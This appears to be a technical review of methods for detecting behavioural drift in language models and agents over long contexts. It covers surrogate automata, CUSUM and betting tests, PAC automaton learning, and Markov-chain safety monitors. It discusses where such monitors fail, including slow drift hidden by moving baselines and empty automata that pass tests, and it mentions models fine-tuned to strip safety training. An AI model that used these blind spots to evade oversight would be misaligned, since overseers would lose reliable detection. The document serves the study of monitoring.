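Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests monitoring deployed models for a change in the distribution of some score given everything that happened before. Model updates and new kinds of users, among other things, can cause such a change. But when the weights are fixed, a language model's next-token distribution is the same function of the whole context at step 5 and at step 5,000. It can change only relative to a summary of the context, which in these tests is the surrogate's state.

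Suppose the coding agent runs its tests with probability 0.8 until one fails, and with probability 0.6 from then on. With a one-state surrogate, the CUSUM test will detect this change as drift. A surrogate with two states, "no failure yet" and "after a failure", predicts both probabilities correctly, so the test detects no drift. The test will not detect even a drop at a fixed step if the surrogate has enough states to count the steps, or if its matrices can differ at every step.

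A claim that the model drifted is incomplete unless it specifies the automaton and the periods compared, as in "an automaton with 20 states, extracted from the first 500 steps, no longer predicts the model at step 5,000". With a better automaton, the test may no longer detect drift in the same behavior. The auditor should therefore fix the automaton's size and the early period before looking at late data. Otherwise they could add or remove states until the test gives the result they want.

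A larger surrogate that also models the drifted behavior can still be useful, because the drift then appears as a move between states. In the example, the move to "after a failure" also suggests an explanation, which a high loss alone doesn't provide. This requires late sessions in the extraction data, because an automaton extracted only from sessions without failures can't contain that state.

### When the model makes good use of a long context

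A surrogate with a short memory will predict text less accurately than a model that uses its long context well. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested three long-context models and found that perplexity kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens, and it always improved more tokens than it worsened. A test based on log(P/Q₀) would count much of this improvement as evidence of drift.

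The effect can be very large for a few tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that 1.42% of the tokens in long government reports were easy for Llama-3.1-8B to predict with the full context but much harder with only 4,096 tokens of context. Suppose one of these tokens is a name that appeared 10,000 tokens earlier, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 while the surrogate gives it 0.001. That token alone adds 6.86 nats, almost enough to reach ln 1000 (about 6.91).

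*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* argues that perplexity is unreliable for judging long-context ability because averaging over all tokens obscures the few that matter. A drift audit has the same problem. A long average may dilute an important change, while a running total may raise an alarm when the model correctly repeats a name from earlier in the text.

An auditor could compare the model's predictions given the full context with its predictions given only the recent part. Setting aside the tokens where the two differ would remove much of the drift that the audit is meant to find, because drift is itself an effect of the longer context. In a document written by a person, the model has used the context well if the full context raises the probability of the actual next word. The model's own output provides no such standard, so a statistical test can show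 that distant text changed the model's behavior, but someone still has to judge whether the change is desirable.

A CUSUM test with a specific alternative, Q₁, is less affected by this problem. It compares only the probabilities under Q₁ and Q₀, so a surprising but correct name adds no evidence if both give it the same probability. However, the test can miss any change that doesn't resemble Q₁.

### Controls against false alarms

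Text late in a document or task may be easier or harder to predict simply because of its position. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) removes this effect from ordinary text by training on sequences rotated by random amounts, so that no position is inherently harder than another. Any remaining fall in the loss at later positions then reflects the model's use of more context. An agent's session can't be rotated, because its later steps depend on its earlier ones, but an auditor can compare its step 5,000 with step 5,000 of other sessions that people have reviewed and found normal.

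If every session has drifted by step 5,000, however, a baseline set separately for each position will include the drift as normal behavior. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar trade-off, which they conjecture no monitor can avoid. Monitors with a fixed baseline raise alarms when agents legitimately adapt, and those with a moving baseline miss changes that are slow enough. An auditor could run both kinds and investigate the cases where their results differ.

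Matched benign contexts, like the filler text in ContextEcho, help identify the cause of a change. The content of these contexts determines what the test measures. Ding and colleagues would have found almost no drift if they had used unrelated coding sessions as the baseline instead of filler.

The auditor also needs to know how well the surrogate predicts early sessions that were not used to fit it. If the auditor estimates the probabilities of ten symbols from 100 visits to a state, the expected error is about 0.045 nats per visit, nearly half the evidence in the worked example. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) reports goodness-of-fit checks and uncertainty intervals for Markov chains fitted to agent traces, and an audit should report both for its reference.

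Repeated testing creates further false alarms. If an auditor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at 20 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing at 0.25% each time keeps that chance below 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can use a test that remains valid however often they look at the data.

Developers of a drift test should measure its false-alarm rate on normal sessions. Ettifouri and colleagues built a CUSUM-style monitor for repetition and uncertainty in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a poorly chosen baseline, it raised an alarm on about 94% of the texts. When they set the baseline from healthy texts, about 60% of the texts it flagged had failed, compared with 38% of all texts, but its false-alarm rate was still above the intended 5%.

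### A test without an automaton

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a baseline model directly with a possibly modified version, without using surrogates. Both models answer the same stream of prompts, and a function B scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity.

The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, and a small neural network φ tries to find a pattern that separates the two models' scores. For each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

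(1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it can't fit the answers it bets on. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor is willing to ignore. If the true difference is at most ε, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and declare a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

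Richter and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B that they had fine-tuned to remove safety training. They used ten checkpoints per model and up to 2,000 prompts per test, with the tolerance set to zero. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original Llama model, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

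They also compared Llama 3 8B with the translation model Aya-23-8B, setting the tolerance to the size of the change caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models and a much larger tolerance, it found none in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

To show that repeated testing causes more false alarms, they applied the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. Its false-alarm rate was 8.3% for two of the three models, while their own test had rates of 4.2%, 0% and 0%. This effect is well established, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each rate comes from 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce at least two in 24 runs about a third of the time.

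None of these experiments measured drift with fixed weights. But an auditor could adapt the method by taking the baseline answers from a model with a short context and the new answers from the same model with a long one. The auditor would ask each question on a separate copy of the context, as in ContextEcho. Detecting small changes would take hundreds of questions per context, compared with 25 in ContextEcho. Even with more questions, the result would apply only to the contexts tested.

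The main limitation is that the auditor must choose what to score. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that it is still unclear how to score complex behaviors such as deception. An automaton covers every sequence over its alphabet and can show the state in which a change occurs.

The drift test can also detect changes in the order of actions that leave their overall frequencies the same. Suppose an agent alternates between editing files and running tests, switching with probability 0.9 at each step, and later switches with probability 0.5. Half of its actions are still edits, so a score based on the share of edits doesn't change. A test based on a two-state Markov chain would accumulate about 0.51 nats of evidence per step and reach a threshold of ln 1000 in about 14 steps. An auditor could also define a score for switching,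 but only if they thought of it beforehand.

The auditor could combine the two approaches by using the surrogate's loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the scoring function in the betting test. The test would then compare behavior after real long contexts with behavior after matched benign ones. Because the same surrogate scores both, its errors would make drift harder to detect but would not raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

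## What have extracted automata verified in neural sequence models?

Extracted automata have exposed real errors in small recurrent networks and described the short, constrained output of language models such as GPT-2 and Qwen3. These studies check whether a model obeys a fixed rule, whereas a drift test compares a model's behavior at different points in a context. None of them uses the transformer reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, and most cover strings of 50 symbols or fewer.

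### Two ways to check a rule

Suppose a network reads a string and accepts or rejects it. An auditor wants to know whether the network accepts any string that a given rule forbids.

One way to verify a network is to extract a deterministic finite automaton from it and check the automaton with a model checker, a program that searches an automaton for violations of a rule. If the checker finds a forbidden string that the automaton accepts, the auditor runs the same string through the network. The violation is real if the network also accepts the string. Otherwise, the string shows only an error in the automaton.

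The other way is to learn an automaton of the violations themselves. The learner runs L* as usual, but the answer to a membership query is "yes" only if the network accepts the string and the rule forbids it. Every "yes" is therefore a real violation that needs no further test. If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network definitely breaks the rule, and the automaton describes the kinds of strings on which this happens.

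If neither method finds a violation, the conclusion is only statistical, because the learner replaces each equivalence query with a comparison on random strings. The guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the automaton is wrong on at most a share ε of the strings in the test distribution. To achieve this, the learner draws the following number of strings in round *i*:

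m = (1/ε) · (i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

If the automaton were wrong on more than a fraction ε of strings, the chance of seeing no error among the *m* strings sampled in round *i* would be below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. Over all rounds, these chances add up to less than δ. With ε and δ both at 0.001, the first round takes about 7,600 strings.

Like the random tests of Weiss and colleagues, this guarantee says little about long contexts unless enough of the test strings are long.

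### Recurrent networks

In 2021, researchers compared two methods on recurrent networks that classify strings: extracting an automaton and then checking it, and learning the rule violations directly. One network had learned to imitate a car's cruise control from 200,000 sequences of up to 16 actions, with an accuracy of 99.91%. The researchers checked the rule that the driver may brake only after accelerating, and only once per acceleration. Extracting first gave seven automata within the time limit, and five of them allowed violations of the rule. But the network rejected every counterexample that the model checker returned. The researchers then generated 2 million forbidden strings from each of the five automata, and the network accepted none of them. Learning the violations directly found no violations in any run and took far less computation.

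The same method found real errors in other networks. In a test on 33,600 file-system logs, a classifier never labeled an anomalous log as normal. The learner still found logs that the classifier labeled as normal even though they contained message types absent from all the normal logs in its training data. For a network that classified 50-letter DNA sequences, every attempt to extract an automaton timed out, but learning the violations ran to completion and found none.

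Another team combined the two methods in the same year, checking the learner's automata against the rule during extraction and using the rule to guide the search. The team quickly found short counterexamples and then extended them. If a counterexample passes through a loop in the automaton, repeating the loop gives longer strings that may also break the rule. This could help in studying long contexts, because an auditor could repeat the loop hundreds of times and test the resulting string on the network.

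The checks took each network's full history into account, but most of the strings were very short. The strings had at most 16 symbols for the cruise control and at most 20 for a network that had learned to match parentheses.

### Guiding a language model with an automaton

A language model can generate almost any string, so an auditor has to restrict it to strings that are relevant to the rule. A guide automaton does this by listing, in each state, the symbols that may come next. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata Under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (Carrasco and Yovine, 2026) defines the product of a PDFA and a guide. Each state of the product pairs a PDFA state with a guide state, much as in the machine for computing KL divergence. To generate text, a program takes the probabilities from the PDFA state, sets those of symbols the guide state disallows to zero, and rescales the rest to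 sum to 1.

For example, suppose a guide allows the EVEN/ODD machine to write at most one *b*. Before the first *b*, the guide allows everything, so the probabilities stay the same. After it, the machine is in ODD, where removing *b* and rescaling gives 0.4 for *a* and 0.6 for stopping.

The guide also changes the relative frequencies of the allowed strings. The guided machine generates no *b* in 25% of its strings, while among the original machine's strings with at most one *b*, 47% have none. A result about a guided model may therefore not hold for the same model without the guide.

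### PDFAs learned from GPT-2

A language model has no list of states to combine with a guide's, so Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, ran GPT-2 and a guide side by side and computed the product only for the strings that their learner queried. The learner compares two prefixes only on continuations that are possible after both, which saves many queries because a guide rules out most continuations.

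The symbols of a guide are often whole words, but GPT-2 predicts tokens, so Carrasco and colleagues define a word's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This probability depends on whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is set to put a space before each word. "Medicine" is one token with the space and three tokens ("med", "ic" and "ine") without it.

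Their first case study looked for gender bias. The guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields, such as medicine, art or computer science. At each step, GPT-2 could choose only between the two most likely options. The learned PDFAs gave these probabilities:

| Opening | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
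| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

With the space, engineering appears only for the man, and without it, only for the woman. An auditor who tried just one setting could have drawn the wrong conclusion about bias. A drift test carries the same risk, so it must tokenize early and late contexts in exactly the same way.

The second case study tested how faithfully a PDFA reproduces GPT-2's distribution. The guide allowed decimal numbers between 0 and 1, written one digit at a time. Carrasco and colleagues limited learning to 30 seconds, then drew 10,000 numbers each from GPT-2 and the PDFA. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference in the numbers (p = 0.86) or in their lengths (p = 0.99). With this many samples, the test would probably have detected a gap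 much above 0.02, so the match was good.

The PDFA matched GPT-2 less well when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. After 300 seconds of learning, it still matched GPT-2 when the numbers were sorted into ten equal intervals, a comparison that depends only on the first decimal digit. With 20 intervals, the difference was highly significant, as was the difference in length. The PDFA was more accurate on the first digit than Outlines, a library for constrained generation, and took 308 seconds, including learning, to generate 10,000 samples, compared with 400 for Outlines.

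In both case studies, GPT-2 received the whole preceding string for each prediction, so no history was missing. But each string was only a short sentence or a single number. The errors after the first digit show that accuracy can fall within a few symbols.

### The probability of a property

*A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) treats common ways of controlling a language model as operations that can be combined. These include adding a prompt, changing the temperature and keeping only the *k* most likely tokens. Adding a prompt, for example, produces a new model whose prediction after a string *u* is the original model's prediction after the prompt followed by *u*.

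Combining these operations can leave the model with no valid next token. Iturbide and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a number in the form "0." followed by digits, keeping only its 200 most likely tokens at each step. With probability 0.434, generation reached a point where none of the 200 tokens fitted the format. When this happens, their method goes back one step and permanently blocks the token that led there. The model can still complete the same strings, but their probabilities change.

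One method finds the probability of a property by starting from the empty string and repeatedly extending it with every token that has nonzero probability. It then adds up the probabilities of all the completed strings that have the property. A test on Qwen3-4B used the recommended settings and stopped at a length of four. When prompted for a number between −1 and 1, the model produced a correctly formatted number in that range with probability about 0.5, and never produced a negative number. When prompted for a positive integer, it produced one with probability 0.78 and a number with a decimal point with probability 0.22.

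These figures describe Qwen3-4B under its recommended settings, which keep at most 20 tokens at each step, and only the most likely ones that together reach 80% of the probability. The minus sign was never among the tokens kept, but the model might produce negative numbers if it sampled from its full distribution.

### Automata that passed the test but were wrong

Iturbide and colleagues also learned automata for the strings that four Qwen3 models can generate when asked for a number in scientific notation. These automata accept or reject strings without assigning them probabilities. A nine-state automaton over 13 symbols (the digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and "e") describes the format. For the PAC test, Iturbide and colleagues set ε and δ to 0.001 and drew half of the test strings at random from all strings over these symbols and half from correctly formatted numbers.

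One experiment used the full vocabulary and a temperature of 1, which gives every token some probability. The models could therefore generate every correctly formatted number, so the learner should have returned the nine-state automaton. Instead, it returned seven or eight states for every model, taking between 40 and 301 seconds. All four automata passed the PAC test but accepted strings that aren't valid numbers. Lowering ε and δ to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B-2507 gave the correct nine states but took 419 seconds, about ten times as long.

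The test failed more seriously with the recommended settings. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 then had fewer than 100 possible outputs, and the random test strings almost never included one. The learner returned an empty automaton, which represents a model that generates nothing, and it passed the test. The PAC guarantee still held because the automaton was wrong on only a tiny share of the test strings, but the strings it got wrong were the only ones the model ever produced. If those outputs had broken a safety rule, learning an automaton of the model's violations with the same test would have wrongly indicated that the model was safe. An auditor should therefore include the model's own outputs among the test strings.

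Another experiment learned automata that recognize the beginnings of strings the models can generate. In 3,000 attempts, Qwen3-4B-2507 produced only "1.23e-1". If that is its only possible output, an automaton for its beginnings needs nine states, one for each of the eight beginnings (including the empty one) and one for rejection. The learned automaton passed the test with only four states, which were enough to follow the output through "1.2" but not to represent the rest. An automaton this limited can't describe the model's behavior after 5,000 tokens.

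The models kept their history in these experiments too, but each prompt was only a sentence or two long. An auditor could instead use a long session as the prompt and compare the resulting automaton with one learned after a short prompt. The learner would still explore short strings, so the automaton would not need extra states to track position in the session. This seems the most promising way to apply guided extraction to drift, though the model would have to process or store the long prompt for every query.

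### Building the chain directly

An auditor can also build a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) from the model's outputs without a learning step. A DTMC has a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with a tool called LLMCHECKER. PCTL is a logic for statements about probabilities over time, such as "the probability that the text will eventually mention a man is below 0.1".

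LLMCHECKER starts from a short text and gets the model's next-token distribution. It keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, up to *k* tokens. It appends each of these tokens to the text to form a new state, and assigns the remaining probability to a state where the process ends. The tool repeats this for every new text up to a chosen depth. It also scores each text, for example for sentiment or for similarity to a protected work. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

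The table shows some of the results. Building time covers querying the model and writing out the chain, and checking time includes loading the chain into Storm.

| Start text and property | Model | Tokens | States | Building (s) | Checking (s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because", then male terms | Mistral-7B | 5 | 255,085 | 23,023 | 25,020 | 0.0365 |
| Same | Llama-2-7B | 5 | 188,108 | 19,128 | 14,025 | 0.0003 |
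| Same | Gemma-2B | 5 | 16,913 | 2,662 | 55 | 0.0020 |
| "Lolita, light of my life,", then text close to the novel | Gemma-7B | 5 | 1,823 | 138 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Same | Gemma-2B | 5 | 1,843 | 92 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| "The exam was", then positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 4 | 185 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| "Our story", readable throughout | Gemma-2B | 10 | 3,906 | 59 | 0.4 | 0.0158 |

For Mistral-7B, female terms had a probability of 0.0030, about a twelfth of that for male terms.

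The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact for the shortened process but not for the full model. In the first three rows, α was 0.8 and *k* was 15. If the limit of 15 tokens never applied, each step kept at least 80% of the probability, so five steps kept at least 0.8⁵, or 33%. The lost probability, which could be as much as 67%, could contain any number of male terms. Therefore 0.0365 is a lower bound, and a result of zero doesn't prove that something can't happen. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because a model that spreads its probability over more tokens loses more of it. For the ten-token texts, α was only 0.6, so the guaranteed minimum at the end is only 0.6% of the probability.

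Each state in this method contains the full text so far, so the chain grows exponentially, like the exact chain of Zekri and colleagues. Mistral-7B's chain grew more than tenfold with each token, so ten tokens would have required tens of billions of states.

One experiment by Gross and colleagues nevertheless resembles a drift test. They replaced "player" in the start text with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" and built chains three tokens deep. Male terms were much more probable after "athlete" and "champ" than after "contestant" and "jock". An auditor could make the same comparison between a short start text and one that includes thousands of tokens from an earlier session. The longer start text would not directly add states, because the number of states depends on the tokens generated.

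### Decisions without memory

Many agents act in an environment with its own states, such as positions on a map. The chain can then use these states instead of storing the text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state to a language model in a new prompt and convert its reply into an action. They then add the states that this action can lead to and repeat until no new states appear. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always produces the same reply.

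The tests covered five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three simple tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Checking a safety property alone can make a useless agent look good. Mistral-7B never fell in, but it could reach only four squares, so it never got to the goal, which is at least six moves from the start.

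In a taxi task, three of the models always ran out of fuel and two never did, and their chains had 6 to 11 states. The largest chain had 691 reachable states and came from Llama 3.2 3B on a stock-trading task, where the model went bankrupt with probability 0.15. The run took 678 seconds. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which reasons before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and timed out on stock trading after five hours.

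This method can cover episodes of any length because the chain can revisit states. However, its design rules out drift, since the model receives only the current state, without the history, and so always takes the same action in that state, whether at step 5 or step 5,000. Most real agents keep a transcript of their earlier steps, so a chain built from prompts without that history may not describe them.

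An auditor could test this by asking for the action in each state twice, once in a new prompt and once after a long transcript. If the actions differ, the auditor can build a second chain from the answers given after the transcript. Comparing the two chains would show how much the transcript changes the probability of an unsafe event. The test would be practical for a task with a few hundred states, but a single transcript can't represent all the histories that might lead an agent to the same state.

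## Do automata fitted to conversations and agent runs detect drift?

Automata fitted to logs have tracked how a chatbot's accuracy falls over ten turns, predicted which agent runs would fail, and warned of unsafe actions before they happened. None of these results shows drift over a long context. Each automaton uses one set of probabilities for a whole conversation or run, and the developers mostly did not check whether those probabilities change as the context grows.

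### Answers that change under repeated questioning

Labeling each turn of a conversation converts it into a string of symbols. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, used only two labels, correct and incorrect. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then sent the same short message nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The messages contained no new information. On 2,985 math problems from the MathQA dataset, "Think again" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at its worst turn, and "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's from 31.5% to 19.1%.

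They modeled these changes as a DTMC with two states. Using 80% of the questions, they estimated the probability *p* that a correct answer becomes incorrect at the next turn and the probability *q* that an incorrect one becomes correct. If the accuracy at one turn is *a*, then

next accuracy = a · (1 − p) + (1 − a) · q

The simulation started from the first-turn accuracy on the remaining questions and applied this formula nine times. With "Think again" on MathQA, the simulated accuracy at turn 10 differed from the true accuracy by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

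Accuracy changes in this model even though *p* and *q* stay constant. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.05, for example, an accuracy of 40% falls to 35% after one turn and 31% after two. It approaches q / (p + q), or 20%, where as many answers become correct as become incorrect. In this case, a measured change in behavior appears as a move between an automaton's states.

He and colleagues call the limit the stationary accuracy and propose it as a measure of robustness. For Gemini 1.5 Flash with "Are you sure?", they estimate it at 25.8%, although the lowest accuracy they observed in ten turns was 36.4%. At the rate of decline these figures imply, accuracy would take more than 60 turns to come within one percentage point of the limit. The estimate therefore extrapolates far beyond the ten observed turns and assumes that *p* and *q* stay constant.

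A close match in average accuracy is also weak evidence that the chain describes the model. Suppose a model answers every question correctly at first. Half of its answers never change, and the other half are right or wrong with equal probability at every later turn. The true accuracy is 75% from the second turn on. A two-state chain fitted to ten such turns predicts an accuracy of 74% at turn 10, but it gives every correct answer an 18% chance of becoming incorrect at the next turn. The true chance is 0% for half of the questions and 50% for the others.

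The scores for individual questions suggest a similar problem in the real data. For GPT-4.1-nano with "Think again", where the average matched well, the chain's log loss was 0.575. That is about the same as the score for a forecast that gave every question a 27% chance of a correct answer (about 0.58). The chain's log loss was much lower with "Are you sure?" (0.193), probably because the model changed its answers less often.

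This experiment measured a change in behavior over a conversation while the model's weights stayed fixed, but the cause seems to be pressure from the user rather than the conversation's length. When He and colleagues repeated 500 questions nine times without a follow-up message, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy changed by only 0.2% to 2.8%. The conversations were also short, since each answer was a single letter. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

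Estimating *p* and *q* separately for turns 1–5 and turns 6–10 could turn the chain into a drift test. If a model gives in more easily as the conversation goes on, *p* will be higher in the later turns.

### From an agent's log to an automaton

Agent runs have more kinds of steps than this, so an automaton needs more states. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, extracted automata from twelve public datasets of coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. Their method works as follows:

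1. Replace each message in the log with a symbol. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is usually the tool's name. If no such rule applies, the symbol records who sent the message and what type of content it has.
2. Arrange the runs in a tree with one node for every distinct beginning of a run.
3. Merge all nodes that the same symbol leads to.
4. Remove any transition that occurs only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

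Suppose a run consists of a user message, a search, an edit, another search and a test. The tree has two nodes for the searches. Merging them creates a loop from "search" to "edit" and back. The finished automaton has one state for each symbol and one for the start, so its size depends only on the alphabet. The twelve automata had between 7 and 43 states. In the cases Cho and colleagues timed, building one took at most about a tenth of a second.

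To estimate the transition probabilities, they count how often each symbol follows each state and add one to every count, so that nothing has zero probability:

P(symbol | state) = (count + 1) / (visits to the state + number of symbols)

The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its probability, so a step with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 0.01 has 6.6 bits. For each run, Cho and colleagues calculate the average and highest surprise, the change in surprise between the run's two halves, the lowest transition probability, and the share of steps with high surprise.

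Measuring the change between the halves is similar to the drift tests described earlier, which compare an automaton's loss on early and late steps. But Cho and colleagues used this change to predict whether a run would fail, and combined it with many other features, including how often the run visits each state, how long the messages in that state are, and how often errors occur. The table shows how well a classifier with all these features distinguished failed runs from successful ones, tested on runs not used in training.

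| Dataset | Task | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safety (safe or unsafe runs) | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop software | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop software | 27 | 0.774 |
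| SWE-smith | coding (synthetic) | 10 | 0.703 |

Without these features, the automaton distinguishes failed runs from successful ones about as well as chance. Cho and colleagues also replayed each run and recorded the share of its steps that the automaton could follow. This share averaged at least 0.997 on every dataset for both failed and successful runs, so its AUROC was about 0.5.

The transition probabilities alone did not predict failure well either. On SWE-agent, two scores based only on sequence likelihood had AUROCs of 0.452 and 0.626. A classifier that used features for each state reached 0.813, but one that used only symbol counts and statistics, without an automaton, reached 0.793. The states seem useful mainly for organizing other measurements, such as the error rate during edits, which a drift test based on likelihood would not have. A low AUROC for failure doesn't prove that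 such a test would miss drift, though, because failure and drift can occur separately.

### Monitoring a run before it ends

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that follows each run step by step, using thresholds on how much the agent repeats itself and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor raised its alarm 32% of the way through the run on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.904.

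However, 84.3% of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would catch all the failures and score 0.914. The published rates also imply that the monitor flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so using it to stop failing runs early would have stopped most of the successful ones too. On the airline tasks, the monitor was more selective, and its alarms were correct 1.27 times as often as random flags would be.

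AUROC is a better measure here because it does not depend on how common failure is. The automaton's features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66 using the first quarter of each SWE-agent run, and almost the same using the first tenth. The AUROC rose to 0.73 with half of the run and 0.77 with all of it.

Much of the difference between failing and successful runs is present almost from the start, perhaps because hard tasks lead to different first steps. This early signal can't be evidence that behavior changed during the run, because the classifier has been given too little of the run by then to include such a change.

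Cho and colleagues report that 97% of the failures on SWE-agent were sudden, with no gradual decline. However, they judged this by how well the automaton could follow the run, and it can follow almost every run to the end. This measure would show little gradual decline even if agents drifted slowly, so the result is weak evidence about whether they do.

The closest they come to measuring drift is comparing the early, middle and late phases of runs. For each phase, they calculated the entropy of the agent's activities, which is higher when its steps are more varied. From the early to the late phase, entropy fell in eight of ten datasets, for example from 1.39 to 0.97 bits on the telecom tasks. It rose slightly in the other two, WebArena and AgentNet.

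This change with position is real, but it probably reflects the normal course of a task. The largest fall, from 1.46 to 0.43 bits, was in Mind2Web, which contains reference demonstrations of web tasks rather than an agent's own attempts. The runs are also short, averaging fewer than 90 steps on SWE-agent and about eight on WebArena, which is less than 1% of the main ContextEcho session.

An auditor could separate drift from the normal changes in behavior during a task by comparing runs of one short task with and without a long earlier session in the context. The automata for the two groups would then describe the same stages of the task.

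### An automaton that remembers one step

Because each state stands for the latest activity, the automaton makes almost the same predictions as a bigram model that also recognizes the start of a run. Cho and colleagues found that the two agree to within 0.0009 bits per step on all twelve datasets. Like any n-gram model, the automaton can't retain information from the distant past.

On SWE-agent, the automaton's state often doesn't include even the agent's previous action. About half of all visits are to a single state for text messages from the user role. In this dataset, those messages mostly contain the results of the agent's commands, so the automaton is in the same state after a search, an edit or a test run.

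A longer memory improves prediction of the next symbol. Cho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty about that symbol at 1.06 bits given one previous symbol and 0.80 bits given two, with almost no further gain from a third. An LSTM that could use up to 50 previous symbols had a loss of 0.507 bits per step, compared with 1.071 for the automaton, though the two losses were measured on different splits of the data. However, adding a second symbol of context to the surprise features lowered the average AUROC for failure prediction by 0.021.

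An automaton with a short memory could still be used to test for drift, but an auditor would have to fit it to early steps only. Cho and colleagues fitted theirs to complete runs, so its probabilities already reflect the late behavior.

The automaton's structure, meaning its states and the possible transitions between them, is little help in identifying which model produced a run. Cho and colleagues combined customer-service runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet into one automaton for each set of tasks. Each automaton could follow all four models' runs completely.

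That was almost bound to happen, since the automaton includes nearly every pair of neighboring steps that any of the four models produced. Replaying one model's runs on an automaton built from another's is more informative, and these automata still followed 96% to 99% of the steps on average. If four different models use nearly the same transitions, a single model that drifts will probably keep using them too, so an auditor should look for changes in how often each transition occurs.

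These frequencies differ between models. Cho and colleagues found that a failure predictor had an average AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.786 when tested on a different one.

### Predicting an unsafe event

An auditor may care more about one dangerous outcome than about every change in an agent's behavior. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of such an outcome while the agent is working.

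To use ProbGuard, a person writes a safety rule, for example that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule contains three yes-or-no conditions, called predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state, so there are at most eight states, and one of them is unsafe. ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs to estimate a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). It adds one to the count of every possible transition so that rare events do not get a probability of zero.

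During a new run, the monitor finds the current state and calculates the probability that the chain will never reach the unsafe state. If this probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in another room. At each step, it returns to the kitchen with probability 0.3, stays away with probability 0.6, and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If returning ends the danger, the probability of staying safe is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. A monitor that intervenes when this probability falls below 0.9 would act here, but it would not if the threshold were 0.7.

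Drift would make this estimate wrong. If the robot forgot more often late in a long episode and its probability of returning fell to 0.1 per step, its chance of staying safe would be 50%. The monitor would still calculate 75%, because it does not update the chain during a run. With a threshold of 0.7, it would give no warning. The underlying problem is the assumption that the future depends only on the current state, which Wang and Wei name as a main threat to their results.

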